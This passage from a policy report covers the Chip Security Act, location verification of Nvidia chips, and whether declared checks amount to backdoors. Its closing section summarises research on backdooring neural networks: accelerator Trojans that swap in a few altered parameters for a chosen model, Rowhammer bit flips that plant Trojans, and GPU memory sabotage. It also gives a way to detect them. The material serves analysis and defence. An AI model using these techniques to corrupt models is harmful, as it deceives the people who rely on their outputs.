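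Foster is a sponsor of the bill and was recalling a private conversation, with nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked about it. The account is still believable, since outside researchers had reached the same conclusion and Nvidia was already selling customers something similar. It also doesn't quite contradict the trade association, because Nvidia's engineers might be able to build a check that nobody had yet tested against smugglers, and a smaller chip company might find it harder.

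Nvidia announced a similar product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. The software lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. Newsroom America reports that Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, told a Senate committee that the company had developed and deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He added that no company could stop smuggling alone.

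IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported on 1 December that Nvidia would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to verify where their chips were. In its 2025 defence, Nvidia had contrasted hardwired controls with optional software that the user controls. That distinction no longer covers everything the company does, because a check that customers must accept to buy chips isn't really optional. The check is still a declared control, and nothing in the announcement implies a secret one.

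### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The bill has changed since 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 defines a chip security mechanism as a "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical security mechanism" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). One of its examples is a periodic audit at the customer's premises. The Department of Commerce would choose which mechanism to require, so a chip could comply without containing any tracking feature.

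Within a year of the bill becoming law, the department would have to require a mechanism on every covered chip exported or moved between foreign countries. As far as practicable, the mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether the chip had been illegally diverted, using techniques already feasible when the law took effect. That wording favours inspections, software and firmware, because designing a new circuit, making its masks and manufacturing it could easily take more than a year.

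Verifying where a chip has gone doesn't require the power to disable it. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, quotes a clause from an earlier version under which the bill did not require a kill switch or geofencing (making a chip work only in approved places). Yuyuantiantan had told its readers that the bill would force American companies to put "backdoors" into chips, and that Foster wanted both tracking and remote shutdown. That description fits Foster's wider ambitions better than it fits this bill. Foster told *MIT Technology Review* of plans for stricter legislation in 2027, under which an advanced GPU would need a verified licence before it could connect. An unlicensed chip would be useless, so the system would amount to a declared kill switch.

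In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other export measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the bill. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that it includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and that the House could vote on it that week. *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (Techkoll, 2026) lists the Chip Security Act as one of the three measures in the negotiated text. As of 9 December both houses still had to vote, so the act was not yet law.

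A location check would miss remote access to AI chips, among other things. The same bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for such access, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld.

### Would a declared location check be a backdoor?

Supporters of software that checks a chip's location say it is not a backdoor or kill switch. The CAIS Action Fund argues that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region, and that nobody could use it to see what a customer was computing. The group adds that operators already collect more revealing information, such as each chip's temperature and power use.

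By this report's definition, the supporters are right that an announced check isn't a backdoor, because it isn't concealed. But the Clipper chip wasn't concealed either, and it still had serious flaws.

Critics' arguments about risk are stronger. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* warns that tracking could create new threats, and that honest companies would bear most of the burden while established smuggling networks adapted. Any program that answers outside messages can contain a mistake, and one that ran with high privileges on every exported GPU would be an attractive target. An intruder who took over the landmark servers might also learn where thousands of valuable chips were.

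How serious this risk is depends on what the program can do. A program that only signs a random number, with no access to the customer's data and no power to change settings, would give an intruder little to exploit. It could run on the server with ordinary privileges and request a signature from the GPU. A licensing system like the one Foster wants would be much riskier, because whoever controlled or disrupted its servers might stop large numbers of chips at once. This is the single point of failure that NVIDIA fears. Critics who oppose location checks because of kill switches are mostly objecting to a different proposal.

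A declared check could also make a secret backdoor easier to hide. Customers would come to expect their chips to exchange encrypted messages with foreign servers, so they might not question an extra one. Publishing the program's source code and using reproducible builds would reduce this problem. Customers could also record every message, and a simple check should need only a few hundred bytes each time.

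The H20 affair is the best evidence that such checks damage trust. China's regulator summoned Nvidia over features that American lawmakers had only proposed. An open and well-designed check might have reassured customers in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, but it would probably not have satisfied a Chinese government that already wanted its companies to rely less on American chips. Supporters have to weigh lost sales and suspicion against the smuggling that the checks would expose, and nobody has a good estimate of either.

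### Trojans that change a model's answers

A malicious AI chip could run a customer's AI model almost perfectly but make it give a wrong answer in cases the attacker had chosen, which would be subtler than shutting down.

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Someone who tampers with them can make the network misread any input that contains a particular pattern. Defenders have developed ways to look for such changes in a model, but Warnecke and colleagues showed in *Evil from Within* (2023) that an attacker can tamper with the accelerator, the hardware that does the model's arithmetic, without changing the model or its software.

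An accelerator has little room to store a second version of a model, so the researchers first searched for the smallest set of changes that would create the backdoor. For a network that recognises traffic signs, replacing 30 parameters, or 0.069 per cent of the total, was enough. They then designed a hardware Trojan that holds the 30 replacement values and substitutes them only when the accelerator processes the target model. The stored copy of the network is unchanged, so an owner who examines it will find nothing wrong.

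The researchers added the Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, which customers load into field-programmable gate arrays. The Trojan made the circuit 0.24 per cent larger and didn't slow it down. The attack is fairly flexible for a hardware backdoor, because the attacker can load the replacement values after the circuit is built.

This attack would be harder to use against a large language model on H20s. Judging by the percentages, the traffic-sign network had only about 43,000 parameters, whereas a large language model has billions, spread across several chips. The attacker would also have to know the exact model. If the model's owner trained it further, the 30 stored values might no longer produce the intended mistake, and the attacker would need a way to deliver new ones. The easiest target would be a widely used open model that companies run without changes.

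Later researchers achieved similar effects without altering a chip's circuitry. They used Rowhammer, a weakness in computer memory that lets a program flip bits by rapidly and repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (2025), Li and colleagues showed that flipping one well-chosen bit of a model's parameters could create a backdoor. The backdoor worked more than 99 per cent of the time on average and barely affected the model's ordinary accuracy. The attacker had to know the parameters and run a program on the same machine as the model.

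*GPUHammer* (2025), by Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, demonstrated Rowhammer on the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. The flipped bits could ruin an image-recognition model's accuracy. This is sabotage rather than a backdoor, because the damage is general and easy to notice. Error correction in the memory can repair single flipped bits, but it reduces speed somewhat. Nobody planted the weakness, so it is a flaw by this report's definition, but an attacker who can exploit it doesn't need help from anyone at the foundry.

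An attacker could also falsify the data an AI chip receives without altering the chip itself. The sensor Trojans that Wang and colleagues tested in 2026 could feed false readings to a model that works correctly.

Owners can test for a Trojan in the accelerator by running the same model on another company's chip and comparing the answers. Small differences are normal, because chips round numbers in different ways. A large difference on one input would be suspicious, but a Trojan would cause one only if the input happened to contain the attacker's pattern.
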